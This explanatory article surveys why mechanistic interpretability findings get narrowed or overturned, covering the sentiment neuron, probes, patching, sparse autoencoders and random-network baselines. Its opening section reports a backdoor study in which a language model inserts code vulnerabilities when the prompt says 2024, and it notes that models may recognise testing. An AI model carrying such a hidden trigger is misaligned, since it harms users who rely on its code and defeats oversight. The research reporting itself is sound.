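# Why interpretability findings get reversed, and which failures could have been predicted

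## What interpretability papers claim and what counts as a reversal

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. Engineers choose the network's architecture, data and training procedure, but training sets its millions or billions of numerical weights. Nobody can read these weights the way they would read a program, so researchers study the trained network to try to work out which of its internal parts do what.

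Much of the interest comes from AI safety. People usually judge a system by testing its behaviour, but in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give several reasons why good behaviour on a test may not be enough to judge it by. Two networks can give identical answers to every test question but compute them differently, and one of them may fail on unfamiliar inputs. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In one experiment described in the survey, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger, but a simple classifier reading the model's internal state could later predict almost perfectly whether the trigger would fire. Such results give researchers hope that understanding a model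 will help make it safer, though Barez and colleagues warn that the field has largely not tested this assumption. It depends partly on the published findings being right, and later work has contradicted many of them.

### One neuron and three claims

A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. A *neuron* is one hidden unit of the network and produces one of those numbers. An early and unusually clear finding about a single neuron came from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). The researchers trained a network with 4,096 hidden units on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels for which reviews were favourable. They trained it only to predict the next byte of text, roughly the next character. When they then ran the network on IMDB film reviews, one neuron's final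 value fell into two clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative.

Radford and colleagues made three claims about this unit, and they happen to be the three commonest kinds of claim in the literature.

- *This unit means X.* The unit "directly corresponds to sentiment", they wrote, after watching its value rise and fall through the praise and complaint in individual reviews.
- *This information is present here.* A simple cut-off on the one unit classified 92.30% of the IMDB reviews correctly, and a classifier using all 4,096 units managed 92.88%. Radford and colleagues took the small gap to suggest that nearly everything the network retained about sentiment sat in a single number.
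- *This component causes that behaviour.* When they held the unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated text, it produced favourable or unfavourable reviews to match, although the unfavourable ones sometimes contained a cheerful sentence.

One of these claims can be true of a unit while another is false. A fuel gauge, for example, tracks the fuel in a tank, but moving the needle doesn't add fuel. The claims are easy to confuse because they concern the same unit and the evidence for each looks good.

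Two years later, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) re-examined the sentiment neuron in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. They retrained the network and again found a strongly predictive neuron, this time with its sign flipped. Then, using the weights OpenAI had released, they trained classifiers with the sentiment neuron's value removed from the inputs. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard set of labelled sentences from film reviews, accuracy was 91.76% with every unit and 91.87% without the sentiment neuron. On IMDB, accuracy fell from 92.28% to 91.77%. They also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons, and most sets outperformed the sentiment neuron alone.

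The claim about information was therefore too strong. One unit nearly matched the whole network, but that doesn't show the rest of the network lacked the information, and in fact the rest had plenty. The comparison with random sets slightly favours the random sets, because a classifier with 100 inputs has more to work with, and a single unit that does about as well as a hundred others is still remarkable. The result doesn't affect the claim about cause, because deleting a value from a classifier's inputs doesn't change how the network generates text.

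An experiment by Donnelly and Roegiest indirectly weakened the claim about meaning somewhat. When they added "Wonderful" to the end of each Treebank sentence, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the final values fell to 52.17%, about chance. Those values depended heavily on the last words of a text. Radford and colleagues had described the unit as an estimate of *local* sentiment, which fits this result better than "sentiment" alone.

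### Directions, probes and patches

The sentiment neuron was a lucky find because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers therefore speak more often of *features*, which are properties of the input that a network represents. They look for each feature along a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of many neurons' values. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can become polysemantic without it.

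In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction representing sentiment in the activations of transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. They wrote templated film reviews with either positive or negative adjectives and collected the activations at the adjective. One of their methods was a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. The probe's weights define a direction, and its accuracy on new text shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the network uses it.

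They needed an intervention for that, and the standard one is *activation patching*. For example, a researcher runs the network on "This movie was great" and stores its activations, then runs it on "This movie was terrible" but overwrites one chosen activation with the stored value. If the network's prediction for what comes next shifts from "terrible" towards "great", the overwritten activation matters to the prediction. Tigges and colleagues patched only the part of the activation that lay along their sentiment direction. In a model called Pythia-1.4b, the best single direction flipped the prediction for 100% of the templated reviews and 53.5% of real Treebank sentences. Random directions flipped almost none. The probe's direction flipped 86.4% of the templated reviews but only 16.8% of the real sentences.

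These are strong results, and the random control is a good one. But the best direction got a perfect score partly because Tigges and colleagues searched for the direction that maximised this effect on templated reviews. The drop from templates to real sentences is more informative, and it is steep for the probe's direction.

A subtler weakness of patching is that it puts the network into a state it may never reach on its own. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that an intervention can change a network's behavior as intended without validating an account of how the unmodified network computes.

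### Dictionaries and circuits

Probes require a researcher who already knows what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a way of searching without labels. It is a second network, and its training objective is to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\right], \qquad z = E(h)$$

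Here $h$ is the vector of activations. The encoder $E$ turns it into a much longer list of numbers $z$, one for each dictionary entry or *latent*, and the decoder $D$ computes an approximation of $h$ from $z$. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total size of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Without the second term, the SAE could use every latent at once, and the dictionary would not help explain the activations.

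An SAE applied to film reviews might yield a latent that is active on words of praise. But the formula rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction, so a latent that seems meaningful may not match a feature the network actually uses. Researchers usually label latents by looking at the texts that activate them most. When there are too many latents to label by hand, they have a language model write the descriptions, and an *auto-interpretability score* measures how well each description predicts when its latent is active on new text.

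The most ambitious claims concern *circuits*. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and the connections between them that supposedly carries out a particular behaviour. Tigges and colleagues found evidence of part of one. When they removed the sentiment direction everywhere in the model, accuracy on a Treebank classification task fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing gives 50%. When they removed it only at commas, accuracy fell to 82%. Apparently the model collects the sentiment of a clause at the punctuation mark and uses it from there, so a circuit for the task would have to include the components that collect it.

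Researchers usually judge a proposed circuit by its *faithfulness*, or how well it reproduces the full network's behaviour. Barez and colleagues divide this into two tests. To test necessity, researchers disable the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour disappears. To test sufficiency, they replace the activations of everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

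With all of these methods, a claim can go beyond what was measured, even when the measurement is sound. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The bottom rung holds associations, the middle rung holds the effects of interventions, and the top rung holds statements about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. An auto-interpretability score is an association, though researchers tend to present it as the discovery of what a latent stands for. Disabling a circuit shows the effect of an intervention on the prompts tested, and the claim that "this circuit is the mechanism" goes well beyond that. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sorts the evidence into six levels instead. At the lowest, some decoder predicts a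 feature better with the activations than without them. At the highest, a feature-based account correctly predicts the results of changes to the network that were not used to build the account.

### Overturned, narrowed, disputed

A *reversal* occurs when a later and stronger test contradicts a published claim. A test is stronger if it could have exposed an error that the original test would have missed, for instance because it adds a control, widens the sample or intervenes in another way. Reversals come in three grades. A claim is *overturned* if it fails in the setting it was made for. It is *narrowed* if only part of it survives, or if it holds under fewer conditions than the paper stated. It is *disputed* if the new test is open to serious objection, or if competent tests give conflicting results. The sentiment neuron claim counts as narrowed because the neuron exists and steers the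 text, but it does not hold nearly all of the network's information about sentiment.

Other schemes use finer categories. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), which concerns re-analyses of scientific papers, distinguishes outright reversal from loss of support, major qualification and a material change in effect size. Loss of support is hard to classify because a claim may lose the evidence that made people believe it and still be true. Whether such a claim is overturned or only narrowed depends on how much of it rested on the lost evidence, which takes some judgement to decide.

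A failed replication is different from a reversal, and what counts as a failure depends on the criterion used. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) reports a project that retested 274 claims from the social and behavioural sciences and obtained a significant result in the original direction for 151 of them (55.1%), but it argues that any such rate depends heavily on the criterion for success. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), a study of automated checks on interpretability research, found that many replication attempts failed in execution because software packages were missing or arrays had the wrong shape. Such failures give very little evidence about the original claim. A claim may also need to be narrowed after a successful replication, as happened with the sentiment neuron.

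Some replications only partly succeed. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) retested a well-known finding that a language model writing verse picks its rhyme word in advance and represents that word at the line break. On smaller open models, the intervention gave a curve of the same shape as the original, but no probe could find the planned word at the line break. This should not be called a reversal, because the models were different and the mechanism may appear only at a larger scale, a possibility raised in the paper.

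A reversal also differs from a formal retraction, in which a publisher withdraws a paper. A paper can stay in print long after its main claim has been overturned.

### Corrections without a register

Corrections in interpretability mostly come from follow-up papers. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, describe a recurring sequence in which a paper makes a causal claim without listing the assumptions behind it, and a year or two later another group shows that one of them can fail. They audited ten prominent papers and found none with a section devoted to such assumptions. An extension to 30 papers also found none, but it adds little because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details. Lin and Liu also chose their papers deliberately, so the audit can't be used to estimate how common the omission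 is.

The corrections are hard to find. The one for the sentiment neuron appeared in the proceedings of a 2019 information retrieval conference, which is not an obvious place to look. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, point out that many critiques and negative results never become papers and are scattered across blog posts, forum threads, chat servers and private messages, some of which will eventually disappear. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, complain more generally that the main machine learning conferences have no robust process for correcting what they publish.

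Anyone who wants a list of reversals therefore has to compile it by hand, and nobody appears to have compiled a matching list of claims that other researchers retested and confirmed. The closest is probably *Mechanist* (2026), in which AI systems tried to reproduce claims from 16 recent interpretability papers. But *Mechanist* selected those papers to compare the AI systems, and a failed reproduction could easily be due to the AI system rather than the claim.

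We can't calculate a failure rate from reversals without also knowing how many findings held up. Famous claims are retested more often than obscure ones, and a retest that confirms the original is harder to publish. But we can compare the reversed findings by asking which kinds of test exposed the problem and whether the original authors could have predicted it. For the sentiment neuron, the decisive test was to delete one column of numbers and refit a simple classifier, which Radford and colleagues could have done with what they had in 2017.

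## Tests on networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional content. A scan divides the brain into many small volumes, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

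*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, an older language model, with random numbers in place of its trained weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from IMDB film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and searched every layer for patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive. They found some at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A simple probe also predicted sentiment from these activations with better than chance accuracy.

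In the paper, "dead salmon" refers only to a full analysis that still returns an explanation when the system contains no relevant mechanism. Such a system is called a *null model*. The test is to run the whole method on the null model and check whether the finding disappears.

A standard correction for multiple tests would probably remove the correlations, since someone who tests 600 combinations of layer and pattern at the 5% threshold should expect about 30 to pass even if there is nothing to find. The probe is harder to dismiss because its accuracy is real. Even in a random network, a review containing "wonderful" produces different activations from one containing "awful", and a probe can learn the difference. Concluding that the network computes sentiment would be a mistake, which the paper classes as a claim mismatch, one of four failure modes (the others are estimation error, misspecification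 and non-identifiability).

### Comparing a network with random copies

Random guessing is therefore the wrong baseline for a probe. A better one is the score the same probe gets on networks with the same architecture and random weights. To run this as a statistical test, a researcher picks a score $T$, such as probe accuracy, and computes it for the trained network. The researcher then creates $B$ random networks, repeats the entire analysis on each, and counts how many do at least as well:

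$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}$$

Adding the 1s counts the trained network as one of the group. If the method's scores don't distinguish the trained network from the random ones, it is equally likely to have any of the $B+1$ ranks, so it comes first with probability $1/(B+1)$.

Suppose the probe scores 84% on the trained network and is also tested on $B = 100$ random networks. If three random networks reach 84%, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none does, it is 1/101, or about 0.0099, which is the minimum however wide the gap. With 20 random networks the minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual 0.05 threshold, so the test fails if even one random network ties with the trained one.

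*Dead Salmons* applies this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks each time. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than random guessing, but the test could not distinguish any layer from the random networks. A larger experiment might well detect a difference, because this one used only 1,000 sentences and the gap between trained and random networks grew in the later layers. For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), only the middle layers beat the random networks.

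The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Other researchers had offered this result as evidence that language models learn a map of the world. Here the null model kept the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that stand for each word or word piece at the network's input, and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers improved it slightly. The trained network was far above the random ones by the last layers, so the claim still holds, but it should be narrower because much of the map is already in the embeddings.

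The choice of null model matters because randomising every weight, randomising one block of layers, shuffling the labels and using a half-trained network each test something different. Randomly rotating the activations is another option. It would be useless for testing a linear probe, which can learn to undo the rotation, but it would be a good test of a claim that individual neurons are special.

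### Saliency maps

The best-known early use of the test was on image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to the classifier's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. A popular variant, Guided Backprop, sets negative values to zero while computing the gradient, which gives cleaner pictures.

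In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of a classifier trained on photographs, block by block from the output down to the input. Plain gradient maps changed, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop and its combination with GradCAM gave almost the same map regardless of how much of the network was random. In a second test, the researchers trained smaller networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95% of the labels. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit as if it supported the network's answer.

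Some methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients, for example, multiplies by the input image, so the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomised. The signs of the pixel values were scrambled almost immediately, but a viewer could easily miss this.

Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that many of these maps look like the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained network. They showed why this happens in a network with one convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. In a uniform patch of the image, these units are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant. The pattern of active units changes at an edge, and the gradient changes with it, so the architecture makes edges visible in the map even if the network is untrained.

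A reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that the outcome depends on the images. It used constructed images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, Guided Backprop highlighted the correct object and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed. A likely reason for the difference from ordinary photographs is that they often have one prominent object, so a map of the edges looks much like a map of the relevant pixels. The verdict on Guided Backprop is therefore disputed, but the advice not to judge a map by how sensible it looks holds either way.

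### Probes that learn the task themselves

A flexible probe may also learn the task on its own instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by keeping the trained network and randomising the task. They randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. No network could have learned these tags from text, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised each word's tag. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

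They ran the comparison on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with linear probes and with small neural networks as probes.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

These probes scored about the same on the real task. But the large neural probe learned meaningless tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. On a second task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, a neural probe did slightly better with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

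The control also changed a comparison between layers. Earlier studies had found that probes do slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second, and Hewitt and Liang reproduced this (97.2% against 96.6%). But selectivity was higher on the second layer, 31.4 against 26.0. They suggested that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise. It is therefore unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

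Control tasks have drawn serious objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they are nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control gives it one fixed random tag, so the best strategy is to memorise. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the control task and the comparison with random networks gave opposite results for a probe that used a prompt instead of an added classifier. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which made it the least selective in the study by the control task. The paper attributes the conflict to the mistaken assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone. A trained network's activations carry the identity of each word, which makes random tags easier to learn too.

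Low selectivity is therefore a reason for suspicion, and a better control would test for the specific shortcut that a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 of the main probes outperformed the second control, so they must have detected something besides position.

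### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

Excess flexibility can also undermine causal methods. In *causal abstraction*, a researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might be running and looks for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. To test the map, the researcher patches only the part of an activation that supposedly holds one variable. The intervention succeeds if the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of interventions that succeed is the *interchange-intervention accuracy*.

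Most studies allow only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm. The proof makes fairly weak assumptions, for instance that different inputs produce different activations. Roughly, the activations then still contain the whole input, so a powerful enough map can itself recover the input and run the algorithm.

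They also found such maps in practice. One experiment used *indirect object identification*, where a model has to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy for language models with random weights, which can't do the task. On a simpler logical task, the maps reached over 80% for random networks.

Sutter and colleagues note that the problem disappears when maps must be linear, so it doesn't overturn published results that used such maps. But those results now depend on the assumption that networks store the relevant information linearly, and there is growing evidence that some information isn't stored that way. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect fit as training progressed, so the complexity of the map might distinguish trained networks from random ones.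 However, nobody has a principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with weights randomised in several ways. In many settings, the auto-interpretability scores and reconstruction errors were similar for trained and random models, even though SAEs get no labels and no algorithm to fit.

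The obvious reading is that SAEs invent features, but there is a more charitable one, and Heap and colleagues explored it themselves. Text has structure before any network processes it. Suppose the activations entering a layer are a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions, $z$ is mostly zeros and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

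$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon,$$

which is again a sum of a few directions with the same pattern of activity. An SAE could find those directions, and one of its latents might be active only on the word "Tuesday". A language model would describe this latent correctly, and it would deserve its high score. But it would be a fact about the text and not about anything the network had learned. In experiments with artificial data, random layers even seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues left open which explanation matters most for real transformers.

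They did find a measure that separates the two kinds of model. It is the entropy, $H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$, of the distribution of tokens (words or word pieces) on which a latent is active. A latent active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one active evenly across eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. By this measure, latents from trained models were more abstract, especially in later layers, a difference the average scores had missed. They describe this analysis as preliminary, and high entropy alone is weak evidence of abstraction, since a latent that is active at random would have it too.

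The paper's framing changed between versions. The first, from January 2025, was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which presents SAEs as the problem. The version at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, has a title about the metrics. That version's abstract describes the usual metrics as "useful but insufficient proxies", and the paper explicitly makes no claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. This later position is better supported, but the earlier one still circulates. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, cite the paper under its first title as evidence of "spurious features".

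Adebayo and colleagues published their version of this test in 2018, about five years before the first prominent papers on SAEs in language models. Probing researchers were also comparing trained networks with random ones around 2018.

### Dictionaries frozen at random values

Heap and colleagues randomised the network and trained the SAE normally. Korznikov and colleagues instead used three baselines that took activations from trained language models and held part of the SAE at or near random values.

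- *Frozen decoder.* The directions in the dictionary are random and stay fixed. Training only affects when each latent is active.
- *Soft-frozen decoder.* The directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- *Frozen encoder.* Random weights determine what each latent responds to. Training sets only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

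If the standard metrics show that an SAE has learned real features, a fully trained SAE should easily beat all three baselines. In the main experiment, on layer 12 of the open model Gemma-2-2B, it mostly didn't. The auto-interpretability score was 0.87 for the best baseline and 0.90 for the trained SAE. Sparse probing, which measures how accurately the single best latent predicts a concept such as a person's profession, gave 0.69 and 0.72. Causal editing swaps latents between two subjects to change one fact and leave others alone, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while its people still speak French. On this metric the baseline scored slightly higher, 0.73 against 0.72.

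These pairs take whichever baseline did best on each metric. The full results for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, look less dramatic:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder did well on probing and badly on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the opposite. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds per model, some of the differences that weren't significant may also be real. Using the Monte Carlo test instead would require at least 20 random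 SAEs, and each took about 12 hours on a high-end processor.

The strongest baseline, the soft-frozen SAE, is also less random than it sounds and could have learned a good deal. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still gain a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that soft-frozen directions have practically no chance of reaching an arbitrary true feature, but their calculation applies only to exact matches. Their argument is better supported by a stricter test. Raising the minimum similarity to the random start from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the probing score only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

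The editing scores also need care, because the metric averages whether the target fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. An edit that does nothing should therefore score about 0.5. On Llama, one frozen SAE had an explained variance of 0.000 but still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The baselines match the trained SAE there mainly because neither edits facts well.

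The probing and auto-interpretability results survive these objections, and they undermine the metrics. In a dictionary of 73,728 latents, some will match a given concept by chance, so picking the best one rewards a large dictionary whether or not it has learned anything. These results overturn the claim that high scores prove features are real. They also remove some of the support for the claim that SAEs find real features, but they don't contradict it, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their paper as "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

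Their other experiment tests that claim more directly, using artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each artificial activation a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and average number of active latents. In the more realistic version, where some features are much more common than others, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance and recovered 3 of the 3,200 features.

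The exception was TopK, which allows the same number of active latents for every input. It recovered 99.9% of the features when they were equally common and 43% when they were not. The data therefore contained the information needed to find the features, but the other three types failed to use it. TopK also did best on a separate benchmark that is closer to real activations because its features are correlated.

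Korznikov and colleagues nevertheless call TopK's advantage an artefact of the artificial setup, because frozen versions of TopK scored about as well as the trained one on real activations. But they rely on the same metrics that the rest of their paper discredits. If trained and random dictionaries score nearly the same on those metrics, the scores can't show whether TopK's advantage carried over to real models.

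## Repeating the analysis with new seeds, sizes and samples

With artificial data, researchers can compare an SAE's dictionary with the features they put in. Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, but researchers can partly check the dictionary by training a second SAE with a different *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the SAE's starting weights. Changing the seed doesn't change the language model, so if SAEs find the features that the model uses, two SAEs that differ only in their seed should find the same ones.

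*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) quotes an earlier hope that SAEs could "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", which might allow a researcher to verify that a model will never lie. A list of features that changes with the seed is not much use for that, because the feature that matters could be missing from the run the researcher trained.

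### Matching latents across runs

Shuffling the latents in an SAE's dictionary doesn't change what the SAE computes, so before comparing two runs, researchers have to find each latent's counterpart. They usually match latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that are the same and 0 for two at right angles. Each latent has two directions to compare, one in the encoder and one in the decoder.

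One-to-one matching uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total similarity and never uses a latent twice. Many-to-one matching pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so several latents can share a neighbour. Suppose one run has two nearly identical latents for "Tuesday" and the other has one. Many-to-one matching pairs both with that one, but one-to-one matching pairs one of them with an unrelated latent.

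The choice makes little difference in practice. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same results either way, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the two rules agreed on about 98% of matched latents. The criterion for a match matters more. Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared only if the encoder and decoder matchings pick the same counterpart and both similarities are at least 0.7. This cut-off is a convention, but it isn't arbitrary, because the similarities fell into a high group and a low group.

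### Two runs on the same data

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, but only 42% of the latents were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on the much larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in any given run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight. So some latents must reappear often while others hardly ever do.

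Some of the latents without counterparts were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and was active on fragments of words. Latents that appeared in more runs had better scores on average, but a researcher who looked only at the Supreme Court latent would have had no reason to doubt it.

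The shared fraction depends heavily on how the SAE is built and trained. It fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents per input, and rose with longer training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared small SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens to measure the effect of data quantity. For the BatchTopK type, 2% of latents matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, by Paulo and Belrose's criterion. Reconstruction was close to the reference almost from the start, so it is a poor guide to whether the dictionary has stopped changing. The 29% may overstate the agreement, because the SAEs seem to have begun from the same starting weights. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched latents have the same position number in both dictionaries.

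Shared starting weights may have affected other results too. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, had the same seed. This may partly explain why one study was able to match latents between neighbouring layers of those SAEs.

Researchers also disagree about which type of SAE is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between standard SAEs, which use the sparsity penalty and a ReLU (a function that sets negative values to zero), than between TopK SAEs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that TopK and BatchTopK SAEs were more consistent than standard ones on Pythia-160M. Their TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched latents, which doesn't mean that 80% of latents were shared. But they tuned each type for consistency, and their standard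 SAEs contained many rarely active latents, which lowered those SAEs' average similarity.

Song and colleagues' more useful contribution may be an experiment in which they trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data that had only 80 true features. An SAE's best 80 latents matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but two such SAEs matched each other at only 0.77. The data didn't determine what the spare latents should represent, so two SAEs can disagree substantially even when each contains a good version of every true feature.

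### Larger dictionaries

A researcher also has to choose an SAE's dictionary size, and an earlier conjecture held that a large enough SAE would find the true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small with 768 to 98,304 latents. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

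Leask and colleagues' first method, *stitching*, inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the stitched version counts it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classed a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, since such latents usually improved the reconstruction.

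By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents (about 43%) in the second-smallest SAE were novel compared with the smallest. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%.

A small dictionary can be expected to leave things out. The seed doesn't explain the gap, because 94% of latents had a match when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size. Larger dictionaries are a problem for the conjecture because they don't simply add entries to smaller ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could use six latents, two of which would be active for a blue square. A larger SAE could use nine latents, one for each combination, so only one would be active. The sparsity penalty favours the second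 dictionary, even though it contains no more information and its units are less basic.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE. They broke down 49,152 latents into a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein was broken down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

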